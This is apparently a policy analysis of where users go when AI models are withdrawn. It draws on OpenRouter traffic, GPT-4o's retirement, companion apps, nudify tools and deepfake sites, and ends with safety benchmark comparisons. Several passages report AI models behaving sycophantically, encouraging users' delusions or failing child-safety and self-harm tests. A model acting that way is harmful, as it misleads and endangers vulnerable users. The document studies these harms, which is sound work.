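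The size of Anthropic's loss also depends on which week it is measured from. Its share fell by 3.1 percentage points from the launch week, when Fable 5 was attracting extra traffic, but by 1.5 points from the week before. Total traffic grew by a third over the month, and Anthropic's own traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before the launch to 5.6 trillion in the last full week of the suspension. Anthropic seems to have lost some of the extra business that Fable 5 brought in, but little of what it had before.

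The main difficulty is that Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the suspension, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. An interrupted time series compares an outcome's trend before and after a dated change, so it is reliable only if nothing else of similar importance happens at the same time. Fradkin had warned about this problem in his work on OpenRouter.

The daily figures help separate the effect of the suspension from that of the launch. From 13 to 15 June, when Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 had not yet launched, GLM's traffic was 36 to 50 billion tokens a day, below its earlier average. Two of those days were a weekend, but Monday was below average too. Traffic then jumped to 262 billion tokens on the day of the launch. The launch therefore seems to explain most of GLM's growth, although it may have gone better because Fable 5 was unavailable.

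A student thesis gives another reason to doubt that many of Anthropic's customers went to GLM. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) used weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026 to estimate how demand shifts when prices change. Demand shifted about 15 times as strongly between two proprietary products, or between two open-source ones, as between a proprietary product and an open-source one (95% interval about 10 to 49).

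If the same held for withdrawals, few users of a closed model would switch to open-weight models. But the estimates come from price changes, and GLM-5.2 was a stronger open-weight rival than most in Lisk's data.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in having chosen a service designed to make switching easy, so their behaviour probably overstates how readily other developers would move. The traffic provides almost no evidence about people who use chat apps such as ChatGPT, because their conversations do not pass through OpenRouter.

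### New models and the habit of using several

Launches are indirect evidence about withdrawals because they show which models people treat as close substitutes. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Fradkin saw use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fall, with no obvious drop for DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Llama. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly that month without visibly taking traffic from any of the models he compared it with. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which replaced Fradkin's preliminary paper, reported the same contrast.

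The Sonnet result fits what happened to Fable 5, as Anthropic's customers mostly swap one Anthropic model for another. Gemini 2.0 Flash is harder to interpret. If its users had come from outside the market, some might leave again when it was withdrawn, but they might equally have built products on it and need a replacement.

The outage study suggests that the people who move are those who already use an alternative, so the share of AI users who do matters. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent over 90% of their usage to a single model.

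Individual users report much more variety. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people in late 2025, mainly through technology forums and professional networks. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two chatbots in the past six months. The respondents were enthusiastic users, with about four in five using AI daily, and the question counted chatbots they had tried only a few times. Still, those who had used at least two could switch without creating a new account.

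The survey also asked paying customers how they would respond to a 25% price rise. Of 69 ChatGPT subscribers, 45 would keep their plan or take a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools altogether. The stated diversion ratio to competitors is therefore 14 of the 24 who would leave, or 58%. With so few people, the true figure could easily be between 40% and 80%, and respondents were asked about a price rise rather than the loss of the product.

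### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The evidence so far mostly concerns users whose provider still had another model to offer. In Italy in 2023, however, ChatGPT users lost the whole service for about a month. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared software developers on GitHub in Italy with those in other European countries. According to Hua, they found that the overall output of experienced developers did not change.

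Steady output does not show where developers went. Some may not have depended on ChatGPT, and others may have found another tool or gone back to searching the web. Some could have kept using ChatGPT despite the ban through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country.

A provider that withdraws a model in one country should therefore count people there who keep using it as a separate group when estimating where users go. Its logs may help identify them. After a block in Italy, for example, sign-ins from neighbouring countries might rise the same day, or accounts with Italian payment cards might suddenly appear to be abroad.

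### What to enter in the calculation

For a general assistant or coding tool with a good successor, a reasonable starting assumption is that 8% to 24% of the users who carry on will take at least some of their business to another provider. The lower figure is the share of Kim's developers who switched. The upper figure adds the 16% who took on a second provider, as if all of them had eventually left. In the first invented example, where a fifth of users stopped, the break-even share was about 32% of all users, so the withdrawal would still reduce harm even if 24% of those who carried on went to the imitator. In practice, many would choose an established rival, which might be no more dangerous than the successor.

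These figures should not be used to estimate where users who are attached to a model go. The developers in Kim's study were replacing a component, and the people in Hua's study had used Fable 5 for only three days. Neither study could identify users who had talked to the same model every evening for a year. A provider could keep 92% of its users and still lose every one of these, which would be enough to reverse the result in the second invented example. Attached users' choices have to be measured separately, and the best evidence comes from companion chatbots and from the users who objected when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

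## Estimating where users of companion chatbots go

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to for friendship, romance or role-play, usually through a character with a name and some memory of earlier conversations. Some people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT in the same way. While a programmer who loses a coding model needs another that can do the job, someone who loses a companion may want that particular one back. A more capable model is little comfort to them if it feels unfamiliar.

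De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, measured how attached people can become to the companion app Replika. They asked 101 users to rate their relationships. Replika scored above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, and only close family members scored higher. In a second survey, 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. A pet averaged 75, Replika 64 and a favourite brand 47. Users expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favourite app as to lose Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more. Both groups came from online communities of Replika users, so they probably represent attached users better than casual ones.

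*Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima, traced both the appeal of GPT-4o and its potential for harm to its tendency to mirror and encourage its users. If that is right, the people most exposed to the harm also have the most reason to look for the same behaviour elsewhere, as in the earlier example where 5% of users determined the result. This overlap is plausible but has not been measured. Some devoted users believe the model saved their lives, including a man who told the Journal it had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

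### GPT-4o, from rollback to retirement

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an overly flattering update to GPT-4o and returned to the March version, which according to To Vima was still sycophantic (too ready to agree and to praise). On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit protest, upvoted 10,000 times, from a user who said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

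In September, emotional conversations began to be rerouted, so a different model could start answering halfway through a difficult exchange. For people who used the original model as a confidant, this was already a partial withdrawal.

In late October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a livestream that GPT-4o was harming some users, but that paying adults would keep it for the time being. Tom's Guide took this as a promise of months of warning before any removal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' warning. Around the same time, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

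People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI had reasons for retiring GPT-4o beyond those it gave publicly. The company had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to push users towards safer models, they said. If they are right, the retirement was at least partly a safety withdrawal.

### How many people still used GPT-4o

OpenAI gave a figure of 0.1% of users a day but did not publish the number of people behind it. A figure of 800,000 circulated widely, and the companion app Nastia used it to advertise for new customers in *Best ChatGPT 4o Alternative*. That figure is 0.1% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. But OpenAI's percentage is a share of daily users, and fewer people use ChatGPT on any given day than in a whole week.

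*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead used an estimate of 100 million daily users and got 100,000 people. That looks slightly too low. If 800 million people each open ChatGPT at least once a week, it must average at least 114 million users a day, so GPT-4o would have had at least 114,000. The 800,000 figure would be right only if every weekly user came back every day, or if OpenAI had measured GPT-4o's share against the weekly total. The Journal's "hundreds of thousands" reasonably describes the range between 114,000 and 800,000.

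Even a correct daily count would miss people who talked to the model twice a week. It would also understate how many people wanted the model. By then only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. OpenAI's percentage is a share of all users, including free users, who couldn't choose the model. If one user in twenty paid, for instance, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could have chosen the model.

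OpenAI said some of the remaining users had needed more time to move creative work to a newer model, so not all of them were attached to a companion. A provider in the same position should find out what its remaining users do with the model before treating them as one group.

### The services that competed for them

Many GPT-4o users could stay with OpenAI and accept a successor, which had settings for warmth and enthusiasm that OpenAI added in response to their complaints. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

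Users recommended Anthropic's Claude to each other more often than any other rival, according to PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* (2026). On TikTok, people explained how to save a companion's personality and rebuild it in Claude. Most of the accounts the reporter found were also selling something, such as a guide or a book, which gave them a reason to make moving look popular and achievable. One creator had moved a companion to Claude about two months earlier, because the August removal had made another seem likely. OpenAI's 0.1% figure excludes users who had already moved in this way.

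Wrapper services such as Just4o.chat and gpt4oll offered the old model by name. The latter charged $4 a month to customers who brought their own API key, or $28 for its plan with the highest limits. Only an older version of GPT-4o remained in the API, so these services could not sell quite the same model that people had lost. When that version is withdrawn too, their customers may go through the same loss again.

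Nastia instead offered "uncensored" companionship and presented OpenAI's added restrictions as a reason to switch. An imitator like this could make a withdrawal backfire. Nastia's advertising shows that the company saw a market, but it doesn't show that many people became customers. A search found no customer numbers for Nastia or the wrapper services.

### What the #keep4o posts can show

Users who objected posted many public messages under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025, the days around the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks; some did both. Few described moving to another service. Lai attributes this to users seeing the companion as inseparable from the model. One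 wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". People who believe this see no way to move their companion to another service, so they campaign for the model's return.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, only 1,331 (2.3%) were mainly about alternatives such as other chatbots or API access. Yet in 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, users argued that nothing else was equivalent.

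The 2.3% can't be treated as a diversion ratio. The hashtag attracted people who wanted the model back, and someone who had settled in with Claude had little reason to keep using the hashtag. Wu excluded replies, where people would be likely to swap practical advice, and assigned each post only one main theme, so a post that demanded GPT-4o's return and mentioned a new app in passing would not count toward the 2.3%. The average account posted about ten times, which gives the most vocal users extra weight. Wu also stopped collecting posts 46 days after the retirement and acknowledges that the data cannot capture longer-term migration.

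*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, reported strategies for preserving a companion through updates in 22% of the discussions it counted. That is almost ten times Wu's share, but preserving a companion can simply mean getting the new model to behave like the old one.

Posts are more useful for learning why some people move and others don't. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, used a language model to search 307,717 Reddit posts for accounts of losing a companion, then analysed about 800 by hand. Many of these users, unlike Lai's, saw the companion as separate from the company and its model. They carried character descriptions, chat logs and saved memories from one service to another. One user's companion had started on ChatGPT and now ran on Kindroid, a companion app. Another had partly "reincarnated"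 a companion on Google's Gemini.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also noticed people who thought a loss was reversible tended to keep trying to repair it, while those who saw it as final were more likely to move on to another companion or to something else. OpenAI may have encouraged some users to wait and protest after the second withdrawal of GPT-4o, rather than look for a replacement, by restoring the model in August after the first. A provider planning a withdrawal could ask attached users whether they think their companion could exist on another service. Their answers would probably be a better predictor of where they go than the strength of their attachment alone.

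### Teenagers who lost Character.AI

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s (Fortune, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, 2025). It first limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit until the cut-off on 25 November. Unlike OpenAI, it offered no equivalent replacement, only tools for making videos and stories.

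The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives, and small developers trying to recruit them. On Seewa.AI, a small companion site, about a third of the photos that users uploaded carried the tag "intimate", so at least one such site handles very sensitive material. The threads are direct evidence that developers sought out displaced teenagers, but not of how many teenagers switched to their products. Teenagers who moved on to something else, such as YouTube, had no reason to post in them.

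A brief search found no surveys, download counts or traffic data on where the teenagers went. The nearest figure is in Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, which reported about 184 million visits a month to Character.AI's website around the time of the ban. That could serve as a baseline, but it covers all ages, so a later fall could include adults who disliked the new age checks, and a rise in adult use could hide the teenagers' departure.

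For almost four weeks, the company knew which accounts it was about to restrict, and their owners were still logging in. It could have used a short questionnaire in the app to ask them which other chatbots they already used and what they planned to do next. The first answer could have helped predict where they would go, because the outage study in the previous section found that social media users who already used an alternative were the most likely to move to it.

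Teenagers who moved to another well-known companion app may not have gained much protection. According to a presentation by Robb, Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews media for children, rates all the popular platforms, including Character.AI and Replika, "Unacceptable" for under-18s. Apps with the same rating may still differ in how harmful they are.

The ban also had a downside for teenagers who did not switch to another chatbot. The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), an article by researchers who studied young users, argues that the ban ended a good deal of creative and playful experimentation along with the risky conversations. The harm calculation should count that experimentation as a lost benefit.

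### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, so companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February of that year. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it. Part of that increase came from people posting more overall, since positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60 a day. But the negative share of all posts grew too, from about 25% to 38%. The researchers found no similar rise over the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal was probably the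 cause.

These posts record users' distress but are a poor guide to where users went. Anyone who left for a rival and stopped visiting Replika's forums drops out of the data. The study can therefore be used to estimate how badly a withdrawal can upset users, but not how many it drives away.

On 24 March, seven weeks after removing the feature, Replika let people who had joined before 1 February switch it back on, but did not offer it to newer users. Existing users, who were the most likely to seek an imitator, then had much less reason to leave, and future users never became attached to the feature. However, any harm it was doing to existing users could resume.

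### Soulmate and the attempt to rebuild

The best evidence on where users go comes from Soulmate, a much smaller companion app. It closed in autumn 2023 after giving users about a week's notice, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. The communications researcher Jaime Banks saw people discussing the closure online, obtained ethics approval within about 24 hours, and asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most coped by saving their companion's personality to recreate it on another platform.

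If most attached users in general moved to an imitator, the share would be well above the 35% at which withdrawal began to increase harm in the earlier invented example. But Banks recruited through an online forum, where people could share instructions for moving, and Soulmate left them no successor to use instead. The answers also date from the days around the closure, so they record what people were attempting, and many may have given up a month later.

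Interviews from China suggest that some users try other services when a companion chatbot is withdrawn. Rules against AI services that induce emotional dependence took effect there on 15 July 2026, and two large chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, dropped their companion features the same day. Qwen removed its companions immediately, while Doubao gave users three months to transfer theirs to a sister app, Maoxiang. Sixth Tone interviewed several Doubao users for *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*. One built similar characters on other platforms, but they all disappointed her. Another moved her data to Maoxiang and also paid for a copy on a different service, but it never felt the same. A third tried Maoxiang, disliked the advertisements and the way characters slipped out of role, and soon gave up.

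A handful of people chosen for an article about grief is too small and selective a sample to estimate a failure rate, but their experiences show why counting new accounts in the first week would overstate displacement. The Chinese case could eventually give much better evidence, because two companies withdrew similar features on the same day and only one offered a transfer. Comparing what their users were doing three months later would indicate whether a transfer keeps people away from riskier services.

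### Grief as a separate harm

The calculation counts grief as a one-time harm, separate from displacement, because a person can suffer either without the other. Someone may mourn a companion for weeks and never replace it, or may move to a dangerous imitator in an afternoon and feel fine. Combining the two harms would make a withdrawal that caused a painful first month look as if it had sent users to dangerous providers.

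The grief can be severe. De Freitas and colleagues noted that Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines after Replika's change. Soulmate's users told Banks they knew the companion was not a person but that their feelings were real, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*. Many had experienced loss or isolation, or described themselves as introverted or autistic. A former family therapist who had an AI companion on GPT-4o told the Journal that removing the model could lead to suicides.

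Reactions also vary widely. Syracuse University, where Banks works, reported that a few of the Soulmate users were only disappointed while others were deeply distraught. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, expected emotionally healthy users to be fine and the most attached to grieve as they would for a friend. The calculation needs a rate of psychiatric emergencies or self-harm after a withdrawal, and none of this evidence provides one. Expected mourning and negative posts are not substitutes for that rate, and a provider that enters zero because it has no figure is guessing optimistically.

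A safety withdrawal should be blamed only for the grief it causes beyond what a later, ordinary retirement would have caused. Providers eventually retire nearly all their models, so most attached users would have lost their companion anyway. An early withdrawal brings that loss forward but may make it smaller, because fewer people have become attached and they have had less time to do so. Waiting, as OpenAI did after August 2025, gives casual users time to leave but may deepen the attachment of those who stay.

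### An estimate for attached users

No study here provides a diversion ratio for attached users, and the 8% to 24% suggested for general assistants and coding tools shouldn't be applied to them. Estimating three parts separately is more useful: how many attached users try to rebuild their companion elsewhere, how many of those keep the replacement, and how many of the replacements are on services with weaker safeguards.

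If 60% of attached users try a replacement, half of them keep it, and half of the kept replacements are on an imitator, then 15% of attached users end up there, well below the 35% break-even point in the invented example. But if 80% of those who try a replacement keep it, and 80% of the kept replacements are on an imitator, the share is 38% and the withdrawal increases harm among existing users. The evidence doesn't rule out either result. Banks's study suggests that a high proportion try a replacement, at least when a whole service closes. The Chinese interviews hint that many replacements fail, and Claude's popularity among GPT-4o users suggests that some of those who move choose a mainstream rival over an uncensored app.

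Until someone measures these proportions, a provider should run the calculation for a range of values, with about 10% to 60% of attached users moving to a more harmful service. If the withdrawal reduces harm across that range, the uncertainty doesn't matter. If it reduces harm for only part of the range, the provider needs to ask its own attached users where they would go before the withdrawal, and where they went about three months afterwards, when those who tried a replacement will know whether they kept it.

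## When users want the harmful output itself

Most users of AI companions want company, and any harm is a side effect. But some people use AI to get an output that harms someone else. The main example is sexual images of real people made without their consent, often with "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

A safer successor cannot satisfy users who want a model to undress people in images, because it refuses to do so. These users either stop or find another supplier. The harm falls on the people depicted, so the harm rate has to include them. The images themselves have no benefit to set against the harm, although a broad ban can also remove legitimate uses such as satire.

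In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people use a chatbot to make such images, and each user depicts two victims a year. When the provider blocks the function, 80% of them stop and 20% move to a dedicated site, where each depicts six victims a year. The number of victims falls from 2,000 to 1,200 a year. The total would rise only if more than a third of the users moved.

### Removing files that people already have

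Civitai is a site for sharing AI models, including ones that reproduce a particular person's likeness. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. About 96% targeted women, and users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since November 2022.

In April 2025 Civitai stopped people earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned models of real people altogether, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic found that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such models.

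Users had begun copying the collection before the deletions. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, a mainstream site for sharing AI models. That is about a tenth of what Civitai removed, but it may account for more than a tenth of the use, since people had most reason to save the popular models. The copies had generic names and did not appear in Hugging Face searches for a celebrity's name. A casual visitor was therefore much less likely to come across one there than on Civitai.

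After a host removes an open-weight model, people can no longer find it easily, but those who already have a copy can still run it at home. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online harms, points out in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) that restrictions on platforms and payments have little effect on images made this way. Removal therefore helps mainly by keeping the model from people who had not yet downloaded it.

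In routine retirements, longer notice helped developers replace a model in time. But when Civitai promised uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models, the copying sped up after the announcement. A host that withdraws such models should probably delete them first and explain afterwards.

A search found no download counts for the copies on Hugging Face, and no estimate of how many images people made with these models before and after the ban. The re-uploads show that the ban was incomplete, but people could still have made far fewer images after it.

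### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, a site where people could share fake sexual videos and commission new ones, started in 2018, a week after Reddit banned a forum for such videos. It closed in early May 2025. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quoted a notice in which the site attributed its closure to the loss of a "critical service provider" and of data.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured activity on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They used a synthetic control to estimate what the deepfake section's activity would have been without the event. The control combined trends from sections of the same forums devoted to other kinds of pornography, which the event should not have affected. The researchers chose a mix that matched the deepfake section's activity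 before the event, then compared the two afterwards.

The deepfake section of one forum, called Website A in the study, received about 737 more posts a week than the estimate. The section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole study period. On Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" were about 103 a week above the estimate, while posts tagged "Fakes" or "Celebrities" showed no significant change. A request board on the anonymous forum 4chan received about 3,294 more posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for fake sexual images, mostly of private individuals such as classmates and girlfriends.

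The increases are probably too large to have come only from people who used to post on MrDeepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a count of 48,734 posts on that site, an average of about 130 a week over its seven years. Website A alone had more than five times that many extra posts a week. It also gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, or some 2,550 over 23 weeks, while MrDeepfakes had 1,880 contributors in total. Some of the 2,550 may be the same people returning after a break, and some may have only watched videos on MrDeepfakes, but other causes probably contributed.

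Better AI tools could have increased deepfake posts without affecting the other sections, and this method would have attributed that increase to the closure. A week before the site closed, the US House of Representatives also passed the Take It Down Act, which criminalises publishing such images, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two events. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, before either event. The 4chan result is statistically weak because the researchers had only nine other boards for comparison, and the forum had been offline for much of late April.

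The study is therefore good evidence that total posting did not fall on these forums, and weaker evidence that the closure made it rise. It counts posts and contributors, not how many people watched the videos. Losing a large searchable archive may have reduced viewing even while posting grew elsewhere.

### Whether extra effort deters casual users

The main objection to such findings is that people who post on specialist forums are unusually determined, and that casual users may stop if making a fake nude takes more effort. Grok offers the best test of this, because X users could ask for an edit by replying to a woman's photograph. At the peak in January 2026, people used it thousands of times an hour to undress others in public replies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Eunews reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate,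 a campaign group, put the total at 3 million sexualised images.

On 9 January X restricted Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, though Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made images for free. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. DW reported that this applied to all users, and that X also blocked generating such images in countries where they are illegal. TechSpot reported that The Verge had found some sexualised edits still worked in the UK after the announcement.

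ISD counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. About 33,000 were from February and 15,000 from March, which leaves roughly 380,000 for the three months before. ISD wrote that by March, Grok appeared to have stopped producing what these users asked for.

Demand on X clearly fell, as the casual-user argument predicts. But most of the requests came between late December and 11 January, so the peak may have passed before the main block took effect. Media attention peaked in the same period, and some people may have lost interest in a fad. The 15,000 requests in March show that some users kept trying after the tool had stopped working for them.

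Nobody has published a figure for how many of these users went to nudify sites. ISD found that X sent 1.3 million visits to the ten most popular sites from December to February, but it gave only the three-month total. A monthly breakdown could show whether visits jumped after 14 January, which would suggest that some users had moved. Even if many did, the harm might not be the same. Grok posted its images where the victim and her followers could see them, and ISD found that public humiliation was a common motive. An image made on a private site does less damage if nobody shares it, though the site may allow much more explicit images than Grok did.

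Traffic data also suggest how much extra effort could achieve at the dedicated sites. About 52% of visits to ISD's top ten came directly, probably mostly from people who already knew the address. Search engines, links from other websites, advertising and social media supplied about 47%. If all of those routes closed and nobody found another way in, visits would fall by almost half at first. They might later fall further as fewer newcomers discovered the sites.

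### Action against nudify apps

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024, and the number had reached 22 by February 2026 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that ten leading sites still received over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of the best-known sites had more than doubled its earlier monthly average, so the others must have grown less or shrunk.

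A 4% rise does not prove that enforcement failed, because traffic might have grown faster without it. Advertising may also have brought in new users to replace those who left. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted more than 25,000 of these ads on Meta's platforms in 2025, even though the company had promised a crackdown in June.

Comparisons over longer periods are difficult because each count covers different sites. The earliest figure below comes from the research company Graphika, as cited by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), and the May 2025 figure comes from ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*.

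| Period | Source | Sites counted | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | Graphika | 34 providers | 24 million unique visitors |
| May 2025 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 31 | 20.7 million visits |
| October 2025 | Indicator | 10 | over 10 million visits |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 10 | about 54 million visits a month |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors a month |

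The two ten-site counts don't establish a fivefold surge in traffic after the Grok limits. The 2026 list includes face-swap and general image-editing tools that lack safeguards, and its figures start in December, before the limits. Also, one count measures visits and the other measures unique visitors.

App stores have also removed nudify apps. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported finding 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store that could undress women, and both companies removed most of them. ISD still found nudify apps in both stores in March, but the same searches returned none in June. ISD's website traffic figures end in March, so they cannot show whether app users moved to websites.

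Closing one site may not remove its operator, so a user who moves to another site may still be dealing with the same business. Among 28 sites that ISD examined closely, it found at least 12 groups of domains that seemed to share an owner, and it thought some owners kept spare domains in case they lost one.

Prosecutors have also seized sites that publish the images. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney seized the domains of 12 sites depicting about 1,200 people, but acknowledged that many others were still running (Lane, 2026, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*). Later that month Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found manipulated images still online for eight members. For 26 members, Google still listed pages from domains that authorities had seized.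 Those listings can embarrass the person named, but they should not count as displacement because they no longer lead to the images.

### A rule that binds every supplier

When Civitai banned models of real people, Hugging Face had no matching rule, so users could move the files there. A law can close such alternatives at the same time, but a voluntary agreement binds only the companies that join.

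The EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Under the legal text, set out in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a provider breaks the rule if such images are the system's intended purpose, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

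The second condition matters most for general products. An image editor like Grok's in early January would probably fall under it, even though xAI, its developer, did not market it as a nudify app. It is less clear whether downloadable models would, because the foreseeable-outcome test excludes results that require "significant technical modification". Shultz and colleagues wanted the ban to cover misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites that place links to nudify apps beside a named person's photograph.

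Enforcement will be hardest against the sites that determined users are most likely to choose. ISD could identify only 14 companies behind the sites it surveyed, and none had a single registration in a country with transparent ownership rules. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. An operator of that size with a turnover of €1 million would face at most €70,000. The ban may remove well-known products quickly and leave anonymous ones running, which would deter casual users more than determined ones.

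The EU rule on nudify tools has applied for only a few days, so its effect cannot yet be measured. Before it took effect, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully settled how it would be enforced. A later study could use difference-in-differences, comparing visits to nudify sites from EU countries with visits from countries that had not changed their laws. The UK would make a poor comparison, because it criminalised supplying these tools in an act passed in April 2026. Researchers would also need to start the baseline well before December, in case providers complied early, and to allow for EU users on VPNs.

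## Comparing the safety of the old model and the destinations

In the second invented example, the result depended heavily on how harmful the imitator was compared with the old model, and the break-even point was 1.87 times as harmful. Providers do not seem to publish the harm rates needed to calculate this ratio, but researchers publish safety tests of how chatbots reply to simulated or scripted users. A test can suggest a rough ratio if it covers the relevant harm and the product people will actually use.

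### Different harms, different rankings

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on 58.0% of prompts in *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, the worst result of the seven models. Claude Fable 5 failed on 2.3%. But GPT-5.4 was among the safest models in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which tests for behaviour that encourages delusions. GPT-5.4 could therefore be a reasonable destination for adults if a provider withdrew a model because it fed their delusions, but would be a poor choice if the concern was harm to children.

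DelusionEval uses real conversations from 18 people who experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. It splits the conversations into stretches of up to 20 messages, has each model write the next reply, and uses another model to judge whether the reply shows any of 16 behaviours. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50.3% of the replies scored for such behaviour. The rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4 (0.31 times GPT-4o's rate) and about 70% for Grok 4.20 (1.4 times GPT-4o's rate).

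Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored about 13%, slightly better than GPT-5.4. But it discouraged people from harming themselves or others in 5.0% of the replies scored for that, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. A provider worried about both delusions and self-harm should therefore run the calculation separately for each, using a different ratio.

### How GPT-4o compares with its successors

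Many #keep4o users said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by comparing GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and romantic attachment to the AI. Each model went through every conversation five times, which produced 2,100 replies in total. An automated judge scored the replies from 1 to 10 on six dimensions.

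| Dimension | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted total of all six | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

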